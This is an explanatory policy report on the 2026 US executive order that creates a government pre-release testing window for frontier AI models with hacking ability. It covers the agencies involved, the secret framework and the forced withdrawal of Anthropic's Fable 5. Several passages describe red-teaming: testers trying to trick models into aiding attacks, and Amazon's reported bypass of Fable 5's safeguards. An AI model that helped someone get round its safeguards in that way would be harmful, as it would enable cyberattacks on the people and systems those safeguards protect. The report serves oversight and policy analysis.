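# Mandated government pre-release windows for frontier AI models: effects on safety and competition

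## What a pre-release window is and how the United States came to have one

A pre-release window is a set period in which a government has access to an artificial intelligence (AI) model before its wider release. Officials test the model during this time, and in some versions outside organisations that the government helps to choose may also use it before the public does. President Donald Trump created such a window in the United States on 2 June 2026 by signing Executive Order 14409. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer can give the government a new model for up to 30 days before passing it to other "trusted partners", such as infrastructure operators. The window therefore has a government-only stage, when only the developer and government testers have the model, followed by a trusted-partner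 stage, when selected organisations also have it but the public does not.

The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, uses "frontier model" to mean a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones of the day, so a model that was a frontier model a year ago may no longer be one. The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also build frontier models, as do DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. The order has a narrower category, the "covered frontier model", for models whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold.

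A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training produces. Developers of closed models keep the weights on servers they control and sell access, so they can watch for misuse, add protections later or switch the model off. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download and cannot recall them afterwards, so a check before release matters most for these models. Yet the US review applies only to closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026), which relied on reporting by Axios.

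### What a window is not

Developers already test their own models, and many publish the results in documents called system cards. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview ran to 244 pages, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. A pre-release window adds a government tester whose salary does not depend on the launch and who may know of attack methods the developer is not cleared to see.

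A duty to notify is a lighter requirement. The developer sends the government information, but doesn't necessarily have to give it access to the model or delay the launch. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 worked roughly this way, in that it required developers to report on models with potential military applications, according to the Axios article *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office.

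A licence is more restrictive than a pre-release window because release is unlawful until the government approves it. When a pure window ends, the developer may release the model whatever the testers have found. Executive Order 14409 expressly gives no authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that this was a smaller concession than it looked, because the administration could not lawfully have created a licence without a statute and the order invoked none.

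Finally, a recall withdraws a model that customers already have. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, a case that the Atlantic Council examined in *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. A recall disrupts everyone who has built on the model, and it comes too late to prevent any harm already done. These drawbacks are a large part of the case for reviewing models before release.

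### What testers do with a model

Government testers do two rather different jobs. Capability testing measures the most a model can do: whether it can find an unknown flaw in a piece of software, say, and write a working attack on it. This takes elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools and repeated attempts, since a poor result may only mean that the tester did not try hard enough. Refusals also hide ability, so testers prefer a version without its protections. Developers frequently supply one, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department.)

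Unlike capability testing, safeguard testing requires the protected version that the public will get, which testers try to trick into helping with an attack. A developer may still be adjusting those protections in the last weeks before launch, so testers can start on capabilities earlier than on safeguards. A developer can often repair a weak safeguard, but a dangerous ability is hard to remove from a finished model, so the practical remedy is usually to limit who can use the model.

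The methods are not settled. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", or how much better people perform a task with a model than without one.

### The bodies involved

The civilian tester is a small unit inside NIST that the Biden administration set up as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (NIST, 2025). By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after the president's preferred term for AI. Most of the relevant events took place under the name CAISI. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the unit makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as hacking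 and biological and chemical weapons. It is also tasked with guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

CAISI is short of money and leadership. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and has no permanent director, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. One director lasted days and the next a few months. The centre has also stopped publishing its research.

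The National Security Agency (NSA) is the Defense Department's electronic intelligence service, which breaks into foreign systems and protects American ones. Under the order, its director uses a classified benchmark to decide which models count as covered. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency wanted access to more than the covered models and was taking a key role in the testing programme.

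The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps the operators of critical infrastructure. Its role under the order comes mostly after testing. It is to help provide security tools, including covered models where appropriate, to organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

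The Office of the National Cyber Director coordinates cyber policy from the White House and often deals with AI companies. In June 2026, it and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios, in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), called this the first time the US government had asked a developer to restrict a launch in advance.

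The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, has typically tested new models before their public release. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays a Politico report that the US cyber director's office asked both firms in September to withhold new models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official defended the request by saying "they're American companies". UK AISI would then test second, although its funding suggests it is better equipped than the US testers.

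### From the 2024 agreements to the June 2026 order

Pre-release testing by the US government predates the window. On 29 August 2024, the institute that became CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI giving it access to major new models "prior to and following their public release" (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). It planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. The agreements were memoranda of understanding with no legal force (Jackson, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, 2024). They did not provide for public access to test results, and they did not include every frontier developer (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

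Trump's officials spent 2025 undoing Biden's AI policy, and Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. CAISI nevertheless continued the testing arrangement made under Biden.

The White House changed its mind because of one model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and said in the same statement that it would not release the model to the public. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, mostly without human steering. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in FFmpeg, widely used video software, on a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

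Anthropic gave the model to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for the work. It expected rivals to have similar models soon and wanted to give defenders a head start. Anthropic had an obvious interest in advertising the model's power, but outsiders could check some of its claims because the maintainers of OpenBSD and FFmpeg had already patched the flaws. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (Willison, 2026) that the restriction sounded necessary. Anthropic had in effect created the trusted-partner stage two months before the government adopted one.

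The federal government acted quickly after that. By early May the cyber director's office had met twice with industry about the new models, and officials were considering requiring the Pentagon to safety-test any model that federal, state or local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). By then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos, so one company's restraint could no longer contain the problem. The leading developers cooperated, partly to prevent harsher measures.

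On 5 May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that it had also renegotiated its two agreements from 2024. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that remained unreleased. The new agreements allow testing in classified settings and let evaluators from other agencies take part. So a month before the order, the government already had agreements to test unreleased models from five large developers. It did not yet have a set period for doing so, a formal category of dangerous model, or a say in who got access next.

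The main dispute was over the length of the period. A draft order in May allowed up to 90 days, and some in industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The White House dropped a planned signing that month. Trump said he was worried about the American lead over China, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*. The version he signed on 2 June allows 30 days, which looks more like the result of bargaining than an estimate of how long testing takes. According to BGR, the signed text also added the Commerce Secretary, whose department has the most experience of testing unreleased models under agreement, to the list of officials to be consulted.

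### Three reasons for a window, and three different clocks

Supporters give three reasons for a window, and they do not fit together as neatly as the single figure of 30 days suggests.

One purpose of the window is to find dangers before release. The Congressional Research Service describes it as time for agencies to probe a model for offensive and defensive uses, and says one possible gap in the scheme is that the review may be too short to identify the risks. On this view, the window should last long enough for elicitation and safeguard testing, plus time for the developer to fix any problems and for the testers to retest. The testers should be specialists with some independence from both the developer and the politics of the launch, which suggests CAISI or UK AISI, with the NSA for classified attack methods. The testing serves this purpose only if a bad result can change the release.

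A different purpose of a window is to give defenders time to patch, which was Anthropic's reason for holding Mythos back. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) also prominently presents early access for trusted partners as a way to strengthen cybersecurity. The people who need the model for this purpose maintain operating systems, browsers and banking software. Government evaluators can help by choosing them well and keeping them from duplicating each other's work. The length of the window depends on how fast these defenders can find flaws, fix them and distribute the patches, and Anthropic warned that defending the world's infrastructure "might take years". The order's 30 days do not help most of them, because everyone outside government has to wait and trusted partners get the model only when the period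 ends.

The government also wants to know what is coming. NIST said one purpose of the May agreements was to give the government a clear understanding of what AI can do and where international competition stands. A few days might be enough for that, and the launch might not have to wait at all. Axios reported that some officials in the spring wanted the government to have first access but no power to block a release. Intelligence and defence staff are the natural testers because they can judge what a model would add to an adversary's abilities or to their own. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, three days after the order, directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. This use of the window is in some tension with patching, since an agency that breaks into foreign systems has a use for flaws that nobody has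 fixed yet.

### When a window counts as mandated

A window is mandated if a law requires developers to give the government access and penalises those who do not. A window also counts as mandated if it is voluntary on paper but developers have good reason to expect that refusing would lose them a contract, delay a launch or lead to an order to withdraw a product. The 2024 agreements were not mandated in either sense. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had no announced agreement of that kind until May 2026, and they kept releasing models without any known penalty.

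Observers disagree about whether the June 2026 window passes the second test. The White House insists that it is voluntary. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray called it "voluntary in form" in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), but described a review window that the government manages. The news site Semafor called it "nominally voluntary" in *White House limits OpenAI model release*. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the technology-minded right, goes further and argues that the order set up a de facto involuntary licensing regime. The Center for American Progress, a think tank on the left, reached much the same view in August.

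Their best evidence is the sequence of events. The government forced Fable 5 off the market on 12 June. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company a green light for a broad launch. OpenAI behaved as if it needed a licence, but because it complied, we can't tell from this episode what would have happened if it had refused.

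## How the US window works, step by step

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 creates the window. It gave three departments 60 days to build a classified test of models' hacking ability and design a voluntary framework of working rules for developers and officials. The departments were the Treasury, the Defense Department (the "Department of War" in the order) acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through CISA. The order is published in the Federal Register, but the administration has not published the framework, so outsiders know its contents mainly from what people briefed on it have told reporters.

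### From first approach to wider release

Suppose a developer is finishing a model that may be unusually good at hacking. Under the order, it can ask the government whether the model counts as covered. Asking is optional, but the developer can't work out the answer alone, because the threshold is secret and officials share their assessments only "as appropriate". Companies want the answer while a model is still under development, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*.

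Officials then run the benchmark, a standard set of tasks for scoring different models. The tasks are secret, but the order confines them to "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the window, although CAISI could still test it under its separate agreements with developers. The order also requires agencies to "maintain" the benchmarking process, which lets them raise the threshold as models improve. If they never raised it, every new frontier model would probably soon count as covered.

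The director of the NSA makes the decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA. The drafting is loose here, because the phrase "such a determination" follows words about where to set the threshold, not which models pass it. BGR follows the usual reading, which is that the director has the final say on which models are covered. The text doesn't limit the director to models that developers have brought forward, so the NSA could presumably also buy access to a model as an ordinary customer and then judge it.

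Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, called the order "a step in the right direction" but worried about how vague this decision is, PBS reported. The White House had tried to head off such worries on the day of the signing, writing on social media, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

Once the director decides that a model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The order does not define access, which could mean a login to a model on the developer's servers or a copy of the weights, with the model's safeguards on or off. The order calls for terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, most of which protect the developer against leaks and theft on the government's side. The term on use presumably restricts what agencies may do with a model during that time. This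 matters because the NSA could immediately use a model that is good at hacking, but the main press accounts of the framework do not cover restrictions on use.

The developer and the government also choose the trusted partners together. The order gives a purpose, to "promote secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure, but no criteria for choosing and no way to settle a disagreement. In July 2026 CNBC reported that officials were dictating the choice, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost by ChinaTechNews).

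The scheme sets no rules for public release. Section 3 mentions release in general only to rule out a licence. On paper, the developer may launch whenever it likes, without any official's sign-off. About a week after the reported "green light" for GPT-5.6, a White House official accordingly told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases.

### What the 30 days measure

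Under the order, the government can have access to a model for at most 30 days before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is itself a trusted partner. The 30-day limit therefore applies to the government's head start over the hospitals, banks and security firms that come next. The order doesn't limit how long the public waits.

Much of the press reported the 30 days differently. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, described them as running up to a model's public release, and Axios used similar wording. This is correct only if a developer releases the model publicly on the same day the partners get it. The order permits that, but the partners would then have no head start for patching.

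The table illustrates the difference with a hypothetical model whose developer first contacts the government on 4 January 2027 and uses the full 30 days. The order fixes only one of the intervals in the table, so the others are assumptions. The trusted-partner stage is assumed to last 13 days because GPT-5.6 was available only to a small group of users for that long, from its limited launch on 26 June 2026 (Center for American Progress) to its public release on 9 July (Forlini).

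| Date | Event | Basis for the timing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | The developer asks whether its nearly finished model is covered | The developer's choice |
| 18 January | The NSA director decides that it is | Assumed; the order sets no deadline |
| 20 January | Government testers get the model | The developer's choice |
| 19 February | Trusted partners get the model | The order's maximum of 30 days |
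| 4 March | The public gets the model | Assumed; the order sets no limit |

Under a "30-day" window, the public gets this model 43 days after the government does and 59 days after the developer's first approach. If the partners needed 60 days to patch their systems instead of 13, the public would wait until 20 April, 90 days after government testers began work, and the schedule would still comply with the window.

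The window causes only part of that delay, since a developer with a nearly finished model would spend some of January and February on its own tests anyway. The wait could also be much shorter, because thirty days is a maximum. A developer could offer the government five days and still comply with the text.

### How 90 days became 30

Trump rejected the May draft, which set a 90-day maximum, hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. For the imaginary model, that draft would have allowed the government to delay trusted partners' access until 20 April. The 14-day window that some in industry wanted would have given them access on 3 February.

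Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the cut to 30 days "a minor win for the tech industry" but thought the signed order was otherwise substantially the same as the earlier drafts. The government still sets the standard for a covered model and helps choose partners, and Cooksey noted that the industry still feared the voluntary scheme might become mandatory. His comparison suggests that the bargaining in May was mostly about the number of days. The bargaining did not settle how long the NSA may take to decide or how long partners may have exclusive access to a model. Either could delay public release by more than the 16 days between the industry's figure and the final one.

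### What the August framework reportedly contains

On 3 August a White House official told Axios that the framework "was complete by the deadline" of 1 August. Officials went through it the next day with staff from technology companies. According to Forlini's sources, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites Semafor's reporting that the administration generally left smaller and open-source developers out of these conversations.

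Before that, the National Cyber Director's office reportedly sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the three companies returned joint edits, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. The developers most likely to face review therefore had a say in the rules for it.

#### Which models it covers

The evidence that open-weight models are exempt is reporting by three news organisations within about a day of the meeting, all citing unnamed people, whose accounts may overlap. The order does not distinguish between open and closed models, so the exemption exists only in a document that the administration can rewrite without telling the public.

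The framework reportedly states explicitly that nothing in it restricts open models after their release (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) relates the exemption to the administration's wish to limit security risks without regulating so heavily that the United States loses the race with China. The article adds that open models did not yet match the best American closed ones.

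That gap is the best argument for the exemption, because leaving out open models adds little risk if none of them can do what a covered model can. But the exemption, as reported, depends on how a developer distributes a model, not on what it can do. A developer that trained a model well above the NSA's threshold could skip the window by publishing the weights, which is the only kind of release that nobody can reverse. Exempting only open models below the threshold would have given most open developers the same freedom without that loophole.

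The definition of a covered model is also uncertain. Axios's sources described it as a closed model with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, and said the framework clearly defines neither term. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, gives a narrower definition, under which the model must show state-of-the-art cybersecurity and hacking ability on performance benchmarks. Officials could ask to review a model because of its knowledge of biology under the broader definition, but not under the narrower one.

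"State-of-the-art" also fits badly with the order, which calls for a threshold that a model either meets or doesn't, whatever its competitors can do. State-of-the-art is a relative standard, so a model can lose that status overnight when a rival launches a better one. Ramkumar's sources expected the framework to cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but thought that Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not have to take part. Suppose one of those two builds a model in April 2027 that hacks as well as Mythos Preview did in April 2026. An attacker could do as much damage with it as with the original, at least to systems that haven't been patched since. The order's threshold could cover this model, but the framework's reported definition might not. Ramkumar's sources also expected developers and the White House to disagree about which models qualify.

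#### How the review runs

At the August meeting, officials encouraged companies to share versions as close to public release as possible. The order refers to models "under development" when it describes the developer's first approach. These are consistent if a developer makes that approach early and hands the model over late. A near-final version gives testers something close to what customers will use, but it leaves the developer with a finished product waiting during testing and less time to change it if testers find a problem.

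During the 30 days, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it. Axios also reported that "employees" would have limited access in this period, but did not make clear whose employees. If the rule covers the developer's own staff, the company would lose some of the use of its best model for up to a month, a significant loss when it could be using the model to build its next product. The limits might instead apply to government staff, as an ordinary precaution of the kind the order lists under "insider-risk". It would also make sense to limit both groups, since someone could steal the model from either side.

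Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review, with no single office in charge. That brings in more expertise, but it may leave a developer unsure whose answer counts.

#### What has come out since

The framework's text was still unpublished in early November. On 13 October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still did not know the framework's scope, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a good deal to UK AISI.

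The most useful new evidence comes from a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to obtain the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal basis (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). It narrowed its request two weeks later. On 30 October the government refused to release anything, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). It did have to supply an index of what it was withholding, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises.

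According to that index, the framework is a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated 31 July. The index also lists 28 records, nearly all emails, in which the government told AI developers which trusted partners could use a covered model before release. The earliest dates from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6, and the latest from 17 September. Officials were therefore already settling who got early access five weeks before the framework was complete. The government also wrote that the partner names came from confidential customer lists it received, which suggests that developers propose names and officials approve them.

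### What the order leaves out

Suppose that on 9 February, 20 days into the review, testers discover that the imaginary model can take over a hospital's network without human help. The order does not oblige the developer to fix the problem or delay the launch. It also does not clearly oblige the government to tell the developer, since officials share assessments "as appropriate". The developer may still give the model to its partners on 19 February as planned. The order could not easily require a delay, because a duty to hold back a dangerous model would amount to the "preclearance" that its no-licence clause disclaims.

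The order sets several deadlines for agencies, but none for answering a developer. The 30-day limit applies to how long the government has the model before partners do, not to the time the NSA takes beforehand to decide whether the model is covered or the time officials take afterwards to agree on a list of partners. If the NSA never answered, nothing in the text would entitle the developer to assume that the model isn't covered.

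A developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model has no way to appeal. Under Section 5, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. Presidents routinely include this provision in executive orders, and it does not block lawsuits based on other laws. But a court might struggle to find a decision to review, because the government has formally only accepted an offer of access. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, argues more broadly that the order rests on wide executive discretion and is meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability in the courts.

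No one has to publish reasons for these decisions, or even tell the public when the NSA director finds that a model is covered. A company that does not become a trusted partner may never learn that there was a list.

The framework may fill some of these gaps, though it is only seven pages long and has little room for detailed procedure. The omissions are reasonable as long as developers can realistically decline a request, because then they don't need a way to appeal it, and they can launch without an answer if they tire of waiting. But Ramkumar reports that industry executives considered it risky to bypass the review, particularly if safety concerns emerged afterwards. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants Congress to require disclosure and judicial review whenever that happens, and perhaps to give itself the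 power to overrule the decision.

### The argument over secrecy

The administration has given different reasons for secrecy at different times. In August it mainly said it had no obligation to publish. The order classifies the benchmark and does not require publication of the framework. An official told Axios that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

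By October the government was making a much stronger claim, warning Protect Democracy in a letter that unauthorised disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". To withhold the framework, it also cited a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information and the confidentiality of presidential and legal advice. To withhold the lists of partners, it cited the same law and commercial confidentiality. It said it could not reasonably separate out any part of the 60 pages for release.

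Some of this is persuasive. If the benchmark were published, a developer could train a model to score just under the threshold, and foreign hackers could learn which skills the NSA takes most seriously. Thieves could use a list of trusted partners to work out where to look for an unreleased model. These reasons apply much less well to procedure, since it is hard to see what an attacker would gain from knowing how long the NSA has to answer a developer or who hears a complaint. The October letter is also hard to reconcile with the August remark, because the national security exemption applies to classified information and the official had seemed to be talking about an unclassified document. The document may contain some classified passages, but that would be a reason to black them out and release the rest.

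Groups on both left and right have criticised the secrecy. Twenty-eight organisations, including Americans for Prosperity and Public Citizen, asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). They conceded there might be good reasons to withhold some parts, but insisted on seeing the "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details". They argued that Congress could not sensibly write a law on frontier models without knowing how the existing scheme works, and that secrecy favours the large developers that have seen the rules. Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, objected to "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world".

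The critics have the stronger argument on procedure, and they have already conceded the government's strongest point. The courts may disagree with them, because a case under the Freedom of Information Act depends on whether an exemption applies, not on whether publication would be wise. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's claims in the documents it reviewed.

Protect Democracy had also asked for records of the legal authority behind the framework. The government identified one document, a draft of the executive order dated 24 May, three days after the cancelled signing. According to the index, it includes a discussion between the National Cyber Director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what it may lawfully do, about legal authorities. The government withheld that document as well.

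## What makes a voluntary window hard to refuse

Executive Order 14409 sets no penalty for a developer that ignores it, but the government can make refusal difficult without relying on the order. It can restrict exports, stop buying a company's products, label the company a security risk, or ask for a delay. Between February and July 2026, it used each of these against Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Export controls

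The Commerce Department requires licences for some exports of dual-use (civilian and military) technology. It usually sets these requirements through published rules that apply to everyone, but it can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies it that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

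*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that a letter takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that usually precedes a regulation. A letter also avoids the usual checks inside government. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the State, Defense and Energy departments do not have to sign off on such letters, and that no interagency review preceded the one sent to Anthropic (S&P Global, 2026).

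The main limit is that export law covers foreigners, not Americans. It applies even to foreigners inside the United States, because releasing controlled technology to one of them counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A developer under such a letter could therefore keep serving American citizens and permanent residents if it could identify them. R Street, a free-market think tank, points out that inspectors can trace exported hardware by serial number. Nobody can trace a chatbot's answers that way, so the developer has to enforce the restriction, and if it can't check users' nationality, it has to cut everyone off.

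A developer that verified its users in advance could keep much of its domestic business. It would still have to deny its own foreign employees access to the model, and Rozenshtein noted that those employees might include the researchers needed to fix whatever had worried the government.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. The US government and UK AISI had helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the release. Teiss, a cybersecurity news site, reported that a person close to Anthropic said the US government had also approved the launch.

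At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required it to get a licence before any foreign national, including those on its own staff, could use either model anywhere in the world. The letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

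The two sides gave very different accounts of the reason for the export control. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He described the export control as a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its product ahead of safety.

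Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the evidence as verbal and the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all of them, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one working exploit Fable had produced.

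Anthropic was not a neutral judge, but it had some outside support. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported for the Associated Press that Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models didn't also pose. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. Yet Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the original safeguards and the replacements and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The bypass looks too minor to justify a worldwide ban, based on the public evidence.

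On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because Commerce could name everyone who would use it. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

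Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before.

Anthropic also promised to give government officials early access to models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to supply staff and computing power for the testing. Some of this continued work it had been doing for nearly two years. But the promises go further than the order, which covers only hacking ability, and Anthropic made them a month before officials finished the voluntary framework.

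Anthropic cooperated with testing before the launch and still lost its product three days afterward. Other developers could conclude that taking part in a window gives them no protection from later government decisions.

### Contracts and the supply-chain dispute

A federal agency can stop buying a company's product fairly quickly. The company loses government revenue and some prestige, but it can still sell to private customers, so a developer with little federal business can ignore the threat.

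A "supply chain risk" designation is harsher. It marks a supplier as a security danger, and companies that sell to the Pentagon may then have to keep its products out of their government work. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the Defense Department gave Anthropic this label in February 2026, after the company refused to drop contract terms limiting the use of Claude for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude.

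The courts are supposed to limit this power. A federal judge concluded that the designation that blacklisted Anthropic was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, but it was still in force on 15 June and the litigation was continuing, according to Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026).

None of this kept Anthropic from launching Fable 5, and the dispute was about military use of Claude rather than the timing of its public release. The dispute matters here because other developers were watching. Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress analysis of the window, points out that OpenAI signed a contract for classified work the day after the government acted against Anthropic.

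The dispute also makes it harder to see the export controls as a purely technical decision. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated them as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking ability. Allies of the administration denied any connection between the dispute and the controls. If they are right, the lesson for developers is to take security complaints seriously, but otherwise it is to stay on good terms with the administration, which has less to do with safety.

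### The request to OpenAI

An informal request is the government's quickest tool, since it needs no statute, finding or paperwork. It can stop anything the company agrees to stop, but the company can also refuse. Its effect therefore depends on how much the company fears what might follow or wants to help.

OpenAI had already begun showing the government what GPT-5.6 could do before the action against Anthropic. A source told Axios that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model on Wednesday 24 June with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it. The source also said that officials had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. By 25 June, the request to limit the release was public.

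OpenAI opened a limited preview on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relented on Mythos 5. O'Brien reported that the administration had approved roughly 20 customers to use the model. OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. It agreed to the process because it thought doing so was "the strongest path to broader availability".

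CAISI ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. Late on Tuesday 7 July, OpenAI announced that it would release the model to the public that Thursday. A source quoted by Axios called this a green light from the administration. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

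The government was probably not the only cause of the delay. OpenAI said the model did not cross the company's risk threshold, but cited uncertainty about how people might combine it with other tools as a reason for a phased release. Altman had told staff he hoped for a wider launch a couple of weeks after the preview, and it came 13 days after.

Pressure to take part can also come from outside government. Ropes & Gray warned in June that voluntary frameworks tend to become a standard of care once enough of an industry joins them. If something goes wrong, a developer that stayed out may look reckless to its customers and insurers as well as to the government.

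### How long each model waited

The table shows how long users waited once a model was restricted. It leaves out any earlier government testing, so the total launch delay could be longer.

| Model | Restriction began | Access widened | Days | Government's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 12 June 2026 | 26 June, for approved US organisations | 14 | Export controls |
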